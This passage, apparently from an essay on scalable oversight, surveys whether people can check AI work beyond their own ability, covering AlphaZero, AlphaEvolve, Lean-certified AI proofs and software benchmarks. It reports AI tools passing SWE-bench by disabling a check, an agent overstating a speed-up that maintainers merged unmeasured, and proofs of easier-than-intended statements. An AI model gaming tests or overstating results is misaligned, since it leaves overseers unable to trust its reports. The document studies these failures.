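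Developers can also start with easier problems or supply some help. Cai and colleagues had five models attempt each problem up to 256 times to find the problems just within or beyond their reach. In each round, a teacher supplied worked solutions to about 20 of these problems, and the models were then trained with reinforcement learning. After three rounds, the share of test problems the models could solve within 256 attempts was on average 9.8 percentage points higher than for the base models. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the share by half a point. But the method needs a teacher who can write useful solutions, and no such teacher exists for a problem that nobody can solve.

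### AlphaZero: learning from the rules of a game

DeepMind's AlphaZero is the best-known case of a system that surpassed human ability by learning from a mechanical check. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) gave it the rules of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, but no human games. It began by playing at random.

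AlphaZero has a neural network that takes a board position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of how the game will end. Before each move, a search uses the network to explore possible continuations. The search spends most of its time on promising moves, so its choice is usually better than the network's first guess. AlphaZero plays both sides this way until the game ends, and the rules score the result as a win, a draw or a loss. Training then shifts the network's probabilities towards the moves the search favoured, and its estimates towards the actual results. A better network improves the next search, which gives the network better moves to learn from.

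Self-play also gives a weak system some wins to learn from. A system that plays random moves would lose every game to a grandmaster and learn nothing from the scores. When it plays itself, its opponent is equally bad, so it wins some of the time, and the opponent improves at the same rate as it does.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training, with 5,000 specialised chips generating games. In a 100-game match it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It also beat the shogi champion program Elmo by 90 games to 8, with two draws. Computers had been beating the best human chess players since 1997, but those programs judged positions using features that grandmasters had designed. AlphaZero used no such features, and it rediscovered the most common human openings by itself. It couldn't have done this by trying every position, since chess has about 10^47 of them,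 according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026).

Chess is an unusually favourable case because every game can be scored correctly, a program can easily play millions of games, and winning is the only aim. A company that trains a model to run a business can't score the result as exactly or replay the year millions of times.

### AlphaEvolve: searching for better programs

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system that applies the same idea to open problems. A user supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores any candidate. Language models propose changes to the program, and the evaluator runs and scores the new versions. The system stores the best ones in a database and draws examples from it for the next round of proposals. The language models don't change, as *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026)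 notes. AlphaEvolve therefore shows that a mechanical check can help a search go beyond what people have found, which is not quite the same as training a better model.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 by 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best, which follows from a method Volker Strassen published in 1969, used 49. Across 54 matrix sizes, AlphaEvolve matched the best known method for 38 and improved on it for 14, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026).

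Google DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known solution on about 75% of them and beat it on 20%. One improvement was an arrangement of 593 equal spheres in 11 dimensions that all touch a central sphere without overlapping. The arrangement was hard to find, but checking it only requires measuring 593 distances to the centre and 175,528 distances between pairs of spheres. AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average.

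Wei observes that a system like this only has to solve the one problem in front of it. If that problem is open, a method that solves it is a discovery even if it works on nothing else. By contrast, a model that had only memorised the answers to its training problems would be useless, because people want it to solve new ones.

The evaluator's results still need careful checking. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to improve a bound on how fast matrix multiplication can be. Each candidate program took about five hours to run. The researchers then recomputed the best bound using exact fractions, because rounding errors could have made it look better than it was.

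### Does the training add ability or bring it out?

Language models have already learned from a huge amount of text when reinforcement learning begins, rather than starting from random play. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives them new abilities or only makes them more reliable at what they can already do.

The dispute depends on a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with their trained versions, using mathematics problems, programming problems and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about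 9% more than its trained version within 128 attempts.

This can happen if training helps on some problems and hurts on others. Suppose the base model solves each of two problems on 2% of attempts. Given 256 attempts at each, it will almost certainly solve both. Now suppose training raises the first rate to 60% and lowers the second to 0.01%. The average score on a single attempt goes from 2% to 30%, but the trained model has only a 2.5% chance of solving the second problem in 256 attempts.

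A base model given hundreds of attempts might reach a right answer by guessing, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the rare right answers on the hardest solvable problems in a set of school mathematics. The base model had solved 25 of these problems, and for 24 of them it had produced at least one sound line of reasoning. The researchers also found that imitating a stronger model, unlike reinforcement learning, widened the range of problems a model could solve.

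Several later results fit this picture. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each, the base model solved all 29. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a base model answer 120 competition problems, but substituted the trained model's word wherever the two models' most likely next words differed. These substitutions changed about 4% of the text and recovered 90.5% of the gain from training. Starting the base model's answers with "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain by itself.

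Zhang and colleagues' experiment also counts against the simplest version of the sceptical view, that training only makes the base model's likely answers more likely. They made those answers more likely directly, without any training, and results on the competition problems did not improve. The few choices that mattered were ones the base model would not have favoured.

The best evidence on the other side comes from problems that base models don't solve at all. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) used artificial families of programming problems that the base model failed to solve even with many attempts. After a long stretch with almost no reward, the trained models jumped to near-perfect accuracy. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, offer an explanation for the conflicting results. They trained a small model on only the hard problems from a mathematics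 set, and it steadily solved more of the problems that the base model had never solved, but it also began to forget easy ones. Most tests mix easy and hard problems, so the losses can hide the gains. Within 128 attempts on a set of olympiad problems, the base model solved 68.8%, the model trained on hard problems 69.9%, and the one trained on easy problems 66.4%. These overall differences are small, so the result for previously unsolved problems is more convincing.

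The model's prior knowledge seems to matter a great deal. *Select and Improve* (2026) trained models on chains of three to five small calculations. Reinforcement learning helped a lot if the model had first seen examples with two parts, and not at all otherwise, even though the model could do each calculation separately. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports more success at teaching models to combine skills they already have, so it is still unclear how much preparation they need. New strategies can also fail on different kinds of problems. Pang and Wang's model learned to work backwards through a function step by step, and got about 90% on problems like the ones it had trained on. It scored only 6% on functions that changed the length of their input, where it mostly went back to guessing.

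Nearly all of these experiments used small open models, so they can't establish what much larger training runs do. The question also has no precise answer, because even a program that picks words at random would eventually write a correct proof if given enough attempts, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge. "Ability" here means success within a practical number of attempts.

Which side is right may not matter much for training past human ability. A base model's one good answer in a thousand could be one that no person would have found. If training makes that answer reliable, the trained model has gone beyond human ability, even though the base model could already produce the answer. AlphaEvolve found its 593 spheres by keeping the best of many proposals from models that it never retrained, so a model's rare good answers can already go beyond what people have found. The sceptics' results do matter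 for problems that the base model has almost no chance of solving. A better verifier won't help with those problems until something else, such as partial credit or practice on easier problems, makes a first success feasible.

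## Can people check proofs and calculations they could not produce?

In July 2026 a one-line social media post announced that the Jacobian conjecture was false. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had obtained the counterexample from the company's model Claude Fable. The conjecture is about rules that move points using polynomials, such as the one that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). A rule's Jacobian determinant measures how much the rule stretches space near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the rule never sends two different points to the same place.

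Checking a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture takes only algebra. The reader works out the determinant, confirms that it is constant, then puts two points into the rule and checks that both give the same output. Checking a proof can be much harder. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* reports that famous mathematicians, including Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner, offered proofs of the conjecture that each contained a subtle error.

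### The Kepler conjecture

Johannes Kepler conjectured in 1611 that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more of space than the way grocers stack oranges, which fills about 74% of it. The mathematician Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, with about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computer programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed twelve referees, who worked on it for four years. They reported that they were 99% certain the proof was right but couldn't certify all the computer calculations. The journal published the proof in 2005.

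Hales then led Flyspeck, a project in which he and about twenty colleagues rewrote the whole proof so that software could check each step. They finished in 2014.

For training AI, the four years are a bigger problem than the missing 1%. Reinforcement learning needs a great many verdicts, and a panel of experts working at that speed can't supply enough of them.

AI-written proofs also make careful reading harder, because they look finished whether or not they are right. A mathematician quoted on skybrian's links page read through an AI-generated PDF without noticing that it described a standard construction wrongly. Another AI system found the mistake by proving that the argument failed. On 11 July a colleague sent the same mathematician a 12-page counterexample from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The mathematician refused to read it and asked for a version that a computer could check, which Claude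 Fable wrote within four hours.

### What a proof assistant checks

In Lean, the proof assistant behind most of the AI results of 2026, definitions, theorem statements and proofs are written as computer code. A small program inside Lean, called the kernel, accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms, the definitions or something already proved. An author who hasn't proved a step yet can write "sorry" in its place, and Lean tracks which theorems depend on the gap. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) points out that once the kernel has accepted a complete proof, nobody needs to read the proof to know that it establishes the stated theorem.

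Somebody does need to read the statement being proved. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives a plausible but false Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. It is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

That slip would do little damage, because the kernel would reject every attempt to prove a false statement. A slip that makes the statement easier to prove is worse. Goldbach's conjecture, which is still unproved, holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose someone writing it in Lean mistakenly defined "prime" as "odd". The proof would then take one line, since every even number is 1 plus an odd number. The kernel would be right to accept that proof, but the proof would establish nothing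 about primes.

Buzzard's post sets out four tests for a Lean proof, particularly one that an AI system wrote:

1. The formal statement means what the mathematicians intended.
2. The code compiles.
3. The code proves that statement, rather than a similar one.
4. The proof is valid, with no hidden assumptions or tricks.

Computers can do most of the work in the last three, though it can take a lot of computing power. Xena's *FLT* (2026) reports that an Anthropic model wrote a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September. Buzzard ran out of memory when he tried to compile its 13 million lines, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The kernel can also have faults, and in July Lean's developers fixed one that could have let a false proof through. Mathematicians guard against this by running the same proof through several kernels written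 by different people.

The first test can be short or very long. A Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Lean's standard library, Mathlib, doesn't yet contain. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena notes that the best evidence for those definitions is that Axiom's system proved the theorem with them. This counts as evidence because a wrong definition of a group would probably have made the classification false, but it wouldn't help catch a slip like the one about Goldbach's conjecture.

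Flyspeck had a small problem of this kind too. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, recount that Hales bounded the density of spheres inside a ball of radius r by π/√18 + c/r, where c could be different for each arrangement of spheres. The intended statement had a single c for all of them. The weaker bound still implies Kepler's conjecture, because for any one arrangement c/r shrinks to zero as the ball grows. But the researchers made this mistake without being careless or in a hurry, and the kernel could not have detected it.

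### May: experts rewrite a proof

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number can't grow much faster than n, meaning that for any fixed ε above zero, it stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture by constructing arrangements that exceed the bound for some fixed ε above zero.

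A group of mathematicians, including Noga Alon, Thomas Bloom, Timothy Gowers, Daniel Litt and Will Sawin, posted a companion paper with a "short, digested, human-verified version" of the proof on the day the proof was announced. Kallel and El Louadi count five authors, while Korbonits (2026), in *The Verification Problem*, counts nine. The mathematicians must have seen the proof beforehand, so checking it may have taken them much longer than a day, but it took far less time than the 80 years the problem had been open.

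They could do this because the proof used ideas they could recognise, and they traced its main steps to earlier work in number theory. Sawin later worked out an explicit value for the improvement. Since then, plby has published a Lean proof of the result in *Erdos90*, so the human and mechanical checks agree.

Bloom's presence among the authors also mattered because he had corrected an earlier claim about AI and Erdős problems. In October 2025 OpenAI said that a model had solved ten open Erdős problems. Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, pointed out that the model had only found solutions already in the literature. A proof checker would have accepted those solutions, because it checks whether a proof is right and not whether it is new.

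### August: ten proofs with certificates

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published on 1 August, presented results by an unreleased model, many on problems that had been open for decades. After finding the solutions, the model wrote a Lean proof to certify each result. OpenAI estimated that the text generated to find the solutions would have cost about $2,000 at its public prices. The estimate excludes problems the model failed to solve.

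Kallel and El Louadi measured how much of this Lean code a person would have to read. A reader could skip the proofs, which took up 20.6 megabytes, or more than 99.7% of the code, and read only the 55.6 kilobytes of statements. But the statements contained 218 definitions that the model wrote for this release instead of taking them from Mathlib. The file on one problem in cryptography had 40 of them, including its own versions of a Turing machine and of NP. A reader has to compare each of these definitions with the standard one, which takes a specialist who also reads Lean well. OpenAI's records listed the code as "agent-reviewed", meaning that an AI system had reviewed it.

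One of the ten results led to a dispute. In mathematics, a group is a collection of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the turns of a Rubik's cube. Every group has an associated von Neumann algebra, and quite different groups can have the same one. Around 1980 the mathematician Alain Connes conjectured that this can't happen to groups that meet two conditions. The first, called ICC, requires certain families of operations in the group to be infinite, and the second, property (T), is a kind of rigidity. OpenAI's model produced a purported counterexample, a construction of different groups that meet both conditions and have the same algebra.

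A critique appeared the next day. 梦晨 (2026), in *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想*, reported that the critic had traced the construction through 37,000 lines of Lean and concluded that one of the groups met neither condition. The critic supported this with more Lean code. Lean accepted the code from both sides, although their conclusions couldn't both be true. Running Lean again could not settle their disagreement about whether the code described the right groups.

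The critique itself had serious faults. Kallel and El Louadi report that an OpenAI mathematician rebutted it publicly, and that other readers found an apparent error in its group theory. The text seemed to be machine-generated, and its author's institution seemed to exist only as a website. Kallel and El Louadi also found the ICC condition in the formal statement, with its usual definition, so some public accounts were wrong to describe the problem as a missing condition. It was still unclear whether the proof that the groups met this condition applied to the groups the model had actually built. A reader can't settle that from the statement alone without trusting that the groups are defined correctly.

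At the end of August, Kallel and El Louadi considered the dispute unresolved. In September, theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, was still sharing the critique's abstract, which ends with the claim that the conjecture remains open.

The conjecture is false, and a second construction and a readable explanation did more to settle this than the original certificate. Zhou (2026), in *ICC property (T) groups without W*-superrigidity*, built a different pair of groups with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, and had a draft proof by 27 July, before OpenAI's announcement. Zhou checked the argument by hand and used Lean for selected parts. He also described OpenAI's construction as a source of infinitely many counterexamples, and explained that its groups differ because one contains an operation that returns to the start after exactly four repetitions and another contains no such operation. MathWorld's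 *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture* now lists the conjecture as disproved and credits OpenAI.

Kallel and El Louadi see the episode as a sign of what happens when machines can produce certified claims faster than specialists can read them. The other August results are more mixed. OpenAI's proof that non-sofic groups exist, which answered another old question about groups, used results by Andreas Thom and Gábor Kun. In *On the existence of non-sofic groups*, Thom (2026) describes posting an explanation of the proof's main ideas a few days after the announcement. The proof's formal statement needed only three local definitions, and Thom had good reason to read the proof because it used his work.

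Henry Yuen had spent years on a problem about quantum games that the model solved. In a reaction that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, he presumed that the proof was right because there was a Lean version, but did not yet understand it.

A certificate doesn't show who deserves credit either. Howlett's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reported that some mathematicians accused OpenAI of research misconduct over the August release. In September OpenAI published a proof, with a Lean certificate, that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. Scientific American reported that Lean "all but guarantees its correctness". The dispute that followed was over whether OpenAI had taken up a method after learning that Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge were using it, which OpenAI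 denies.

### October: 722 manuscripts

In October OpenAI released a set of 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. It has withdrawn three because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. This is consistent with Lean catching mistakes, but three papers are too few to show that it does. If errors were equally common in both groups, there would still be about a one in six chance (0.55³) that all three papers lacked Lean code. The three also shared the same error, so they may count as only one independent case.

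A paper can come with Lean code that doesn't prove its main result. Of 290 results that came with code, Xena estimates that about 38 had code that didn't even state the main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from later in the paper. OpenAI hadn't claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily have assumed it did.

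Buzzard wrote in November that for many of the papers nobody had yet worked through the four tests, although he had no reason to expect the papers to fail. A specialist who needed three days for each of 722 papers would take about ten years to read them all.

The difference between code and paper appeared again in December. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) describes six new OpenAI papers on spaces that have the overall shape of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. According to a public build report, Lean accepted a proof that one such space exists, which is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The papers make the stronger claim that infinitely many exist.

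### November: the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how prime numbers are distributed. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, says the proof came with a four-page note and no paper. Reading its 17 million lines of Lean at one line a second, without a break, would take more than six months.

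The Lean community certified the proof the next day. Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, which says that every zero of the Riemann zeta function, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, has real part ½. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described this statement more than a year earlier in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. They had also used the surrounding definitions to prove Dirichlet's theorem on primes, a result known since the nineteenth century. A badly wrong definition would probably have made that proof fail. Nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit a proof of the hypothesis, because nobody had one at the time.

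The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers confirmed that Alpöge had proved this statement and not a similar one. They wrote a separate file that contained only the statement and used only Mathlib. Two independent tools then compared that statement with Alpöge's theorem and found an exact match. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several kernels accepted the proof. Two of those kernels come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory is sound.

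Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran separate checks. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that an independent kernel checked all 1,484,729 declarations behind it without finding an error. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which six kernels also accepted in a five-hour run.

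### Why some results settled faster than others

The Riemann proof is far longer than the disputed proof about groups, yet people had much less trouble checking it. This seems to be in large part because of where its formal statement came from.

| Result | Formal statement | Local definitions in it | How people came to accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distances (May) | Not part of the first check | – | Experts rewrote the proof in readable form |
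| Non-sofic groups (August) | Written for the release | 3 | An expert explained it within days |
| Connes's conjecture (August) | Written for the release | 22 | Still in dispute after four weeks; other counterexamples followed |
| Riemann hypothesis (November) | Already in Mathlib | None | The Lean community certified it the next day |

Fame also helped, because dozens of people will spend a weekend compiling a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, while few will do that for a conjecture about von Neumann algebras. The unit-distance proof also shows that experts can check a proof without a formal statement if they can follow the argument. But experts could not have followed 17 million lines in a day, however interested they were. They could certify that result only because the part that needed their judgement was short and they had judged it long before.

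*The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman* (Singal, 2026) recounts that the Riemann proof also attracted a widely shared "debunking". Anyone who doubts the proof can compile it and repeat the comparison with Mathlib's statement. In August a doubter had to work out whether 22 new definitions meant what they should.

This preparation is like writing tests for a program. Once experts have vetted a statement, a computer can check any number of attempts to prove it, from any generator, however capable. The method works best for questions that people have already asked. When a model finds a new bound or proposes a new theorem, the exact statement is part of the discovery, so nobody can vet it in advance. People can still vet the definitions in advance, and a new theorem written entirely in Mathlib's terms might take only minutes to read.

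Kallel and El Louadi argue that computers can never take over this last piece of reading. To confirm that a formal statement matches an informal question, software needs a formal version of the question to compare the statement with, and then somebody has to confirm that this version matches the question. This repeats until a person judges that some piece of code means what people intended. The argument is convincing if the aim is certainty, but it doesn't rule out software that finds most of the mistakes, for example by testing whether a definition gives the right answer in familiar cases.

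### Calculations and answer keys

Physicists usually check calculations without a proof assistant. If they have already solved a set of problems, they can compare a model's answers with their own, but people make mistakes when they write answer keys.

Suppose people write an answer key with 50 answers and get three wrong. A model that solves every problem correctly will score 94%, and training against the key will push it towards the three human mistakes. Somebody may find the errors by rechecking the answers where the model and the key differ, but nobody has a reason to recheck an answer if the model made the same mistake as the people.

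If an answer comes with no working and there is no answer key, checking it can mean redoing the whole calculation, as with the sum of two 900-digit numbers. Physicists have some quicker tests, such as whether a new formula reduces to a known one in a simple case, but a wrong formula can pass them. The difference in effort between finding an answer and checking it is much larger for the Jacobian counterexample, which people can check without seeing how it was found.

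### Proofs that nobody has read

In 1979 the computer scientists Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem only after other people have read its proof, doubted it, simplified it, taught it and used it. They thought formal proofs about computer programs could not earn the same trust, because these were so long and dull that nobody would do any of this. On this view, an unread proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not yet be mathematical knowledge, even if a proof checker's kernel had accepted it.

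This argument is now much less convincing as a claim about correctness. After four years, twelve referees were 99% certain of the proof of the Kepler conjecture, and the kernels that checked the Riemann proof leave much less room for doubt. But the social process that the argument describes still takes place, and much of it now concerns definitions instead of proofs. Mathlib's definitions are trustworthy because many people have read them, argued about them and used them to prove other theorems. The 22 definitions in OpenAI's statement of the Connes conjecture had not been through that process.

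The objection matters even less for training AI. A training signal has to show whether a proof is correct, which doesn't require anyone to understand it. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) describes mathematics in Lean as a setting for reinforcement learning in which the model searches for a chain of correct steps and the compiler acts as "an incorruptible referee". DeepMind built its AlphaProof system around Lean on this principle, so it could reward a proof that no person had read, as long as the statement was right.

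The statements used for training are often faulty. Developers need many problems, so specialists can't vet each one as carefully as they would a statement of the Riemann hypothesis. 梦晨's article mentions an audit of five widely used sets of Lean problems that produced 4,833 findings, including false statements, vacuously true theorems and unsound axioms. Some of the faulty problems had accepted proofs from models. A false statement mostly wastes effort, because it has no valid proof. A statement that is easier than intended rewards the model for worthless work, though this might do less harm than a wrong answer key, because the model has at least proved something true.

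A proof can be correct without being useful to people. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide to the Riemann proof with the help of three AI systems. It derives the hypothesis from a central inequality, which it reduces to thirteen further hypotheses. The guide proves none of these outright and relies on the Lean code for the rest. Hardly anyone can yet explain why the Riemann hypothesis is true, even though people know that it is.

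Mathematicians differ over how much to worry about this. *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture* (2026) favours formal proofs that help people understand an argument over code that merely verifies the final statement. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large effort to formalise mathematics but warn that a rushed one could do lasting damage.

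A kernel checks only whether a proof is correct, so training against the kernel alone does not reward clarity. Developers could also reward short proofs, since length is easy to measure, and the cut from 17 million lines to 76,000 suggests that proofs could be made much shorter. But short proofs can be very hard to follow. To reward clarity, developers would need human judges or models that predict what people would understand, and neither is as reliable as a kernel.

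## Can people check software, products and physical designs?

Few programs come with a formal statement of what they should do, so programmers mostly check software by running tests and reading the code. A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the one the programmer expected. Passing is therefore good evidence only about the kinds of input the programmer thought of.

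### What tests let through

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 coding tasks based on real problem reports from open-source projects. A model gets a report and the project's code, and proposes a change. The benchmark then runs the test files that the project's developers edited when they fixed the same problem.

One bug report came from SymPy, a library for doing algebra by computer. In a certain mode, creating the point (1, 2) produced an error about imaginary coordinates, although neither number is imaginary. The developers fixed the faulty check, but an AI tool switched it off in that mode. With the tool's change, SymPy would accept points that do have imaginary coordinates, but the change passed the tests because none of them included such a point.

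Wang, Pradel and Liu describe this case in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), a study of benchmark-passing changes by three AI tools. When the researchers ran all of each project's tests, not just those in the edited files, 7.8% of the passing changes failed. They also had a language model write tests to compare the AI's changes with the developers' own, and 29.6% of the passing changes behaved differently. A difference isn't always a mistake, so they examined 77 of these changes by hand and judged 28.6% of them certainly wrong. They estimate that about 11% of all passing changes are wrong.

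That 11% is the share of accepted changes that were wrong. The false acceptance rate, the share of wrong changes that the tests accept, is a little higher. The tools' changes passed the tests on about 58% of tasks. Out of 100 tasks, then, about six changes passed but were wrong and 42 failed, so the tests accepted six of 48 wrong changes, or about 13%. At that rate, most passing changes would be wrong on tasks that a model rarely solves.

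Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks, and estimates that about 30% of them are broken. Some tests require details that aren't in the task description, while others check so little that an incomplete fix passes. Before the audit, the best models' scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model scoring 80% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

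### Would the maintainers accept it?

The maintainers of an open-source project decide which proposed changes, called pull requests or PRs, to merge into the project. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reports how four maintainers from three projects judged 296 changes written by five AI models from 2024 and 2025. Of these changes, 265 had passed the SWE-bench benchmark's tests.

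The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore treated 68% as the maximum score, so a model that had 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. On this scale, the models' test scores were on average 24 percentage points higher than their scores from maintainers. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some rejected changes were badly written, some broke other code, and some didn't fix the problem.

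The 68% figure is a reason for caution about using human verdicts as a training signal, because experienced people rejected almost a third of the code that their own projects had accepted. On average they rated the human-written changes as about 90% of the way to acceptable, so much of the disagreement was probably about small remaining fixes.

METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. They had one attempt each, while a human developer normally gets comments and tries again, and newer models may do better. METR's *Notes*, which lists its shorter studies up to 16 November 2026, includes no repeat of this one. The study shows that experts notice faults that tests miss. But the human fixes in the sample averaged only about 17 lines, and the maintainers could presumably have written them, so the study can't show how well experts would judge code they couldn't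 write themselves.

The nearest thing to a follow-up comes from Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks for which maintainers wrote down what they would require before merging a change. One task required the model to send every warning through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output is identical today, so an ordinary test can't detect the difference, but if somebody later changes where the function sends warnings, those remaining lines will go to the wrong place.

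Opus 4.8 scored highest in June 2026, with 51.8% on all the tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that Cognition has since moved its public leaderboard to a newer version of the benchmark, so these scores are dated. The effort needed to build the check is more lasting evidence. Maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, or over 6,000 hours in all, turning their judgement into something a computer could apply repeatedly. An AI model still has to grade less tangible qualities, such as readability.

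### How many faults reviewers find

METR's maintainers found many faults, but nobody knows how many they missed. Researchers can measure how many faults reviewers miss by planting some in code. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 people, most of them professional developers, to review about 140 lines of code for managing employees' holidays. The code contained an ordinary bug and one of two security flaws. One flaw allowed SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field meant for data. The other let a user exploit the program by entering a negative number where only a positive one made sense.

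After the first review, the researchers warned everyone that the code had a security flaw, without saying what or where it was, and let those who had missed it look again.

| Planted fault | Found at first | Found after the warning | Never found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bug | 76 of 146 | 0 | 70 |
| SQL injection | 52 of 80 | 13 | 15 |
| Unchecked negative number | 14 of 66 | 7 | 45 |

The two security flaws have the same cause, a failure to check what the user typed, and both were visible in the code. But SQL injection is a standard textbook example, and many reviewers said they spotted it because they had seen it before. If reviewers worked independently, three would have a 95% chance of catching the SQL injection, but catching the negative number would take 13. In practice even 13 might not be enough, because people tend to miss the same unfamiliar things. This is discouraging for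 code written by a model more capable than its reviewers, since the model's mistakes may not look like any in the textbooks.

Pointing out a flaw helps people much more than warning them that one exists. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), developers working alone found a median of half the planted faults. Others, who started from a written review listing every planted fault, usually kept the whole list. This fits Christiano's view that flaws are easy to confirm once somebody has found them. The support is weak, though, because reviewers given a ChatGPT review also kept most of its comments, many of them about trivial matters. Some may have kept comments without checking them.

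Everyday review may find fewer faults than these experiments suggest. *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues against human inspection of code, cites earlier research in which reviewers mostly corrected style and suggested small improvements. One of those studies concluded that reviews at Microsoft "do not find bugs" of the deep, logical kind. Reviewers do catch some serious problems. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) identified 516 reviews of Google's Chromium OS that caught security defects, and 239 defects that escaped review. The researchers collected the two groups separately, so these numbers don't give a detection rate.

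Reviewers often don't run a check even when one is available. Devin, an AI agent, submitted a change to the scheduling software Cal.com and claimed that it cut a calculation from six seconds to 70 milliseconds. Maintainers merged it 1.1 hours later, and none reported repeating the measurement. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,262 attempts by AI agents to make software faster in *Merged, Not Measured*. They re-ran 30 that maintainers had merged. Eighteen were as fast as promised, three fell short, and nine gave no significant gain or made things slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed what the program did on untested inputs.

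The maintainers seem to have relied heavily on reputation. Qi and colleagues found that maintainers accepted about a third of changes from agents with little or no record of success in a project, and 70% from agents with a good record. Relying on reputation saves busy maintainers time, but the resulting decisions would be a poor training signal because they would reward an agent for its past work instead of the change under review.

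### Phones, refrigerators and air conditioners

Leike counts consumer goods as evidence that checking is easier than producing, even though most shoppers know far less about a product than a maintainer knows about a project's code. Comparing two smartphones is much easier than building a better one, even for fuzzy qualities such as how pleasant a phone is to hold. Buyers also learn from each other's reviews. Leike makes an exception for nutritional supplements, which often contain less of the active ingredient than the label states. Detecting this takes laboratory equipment, so the market is full of low-quality products.

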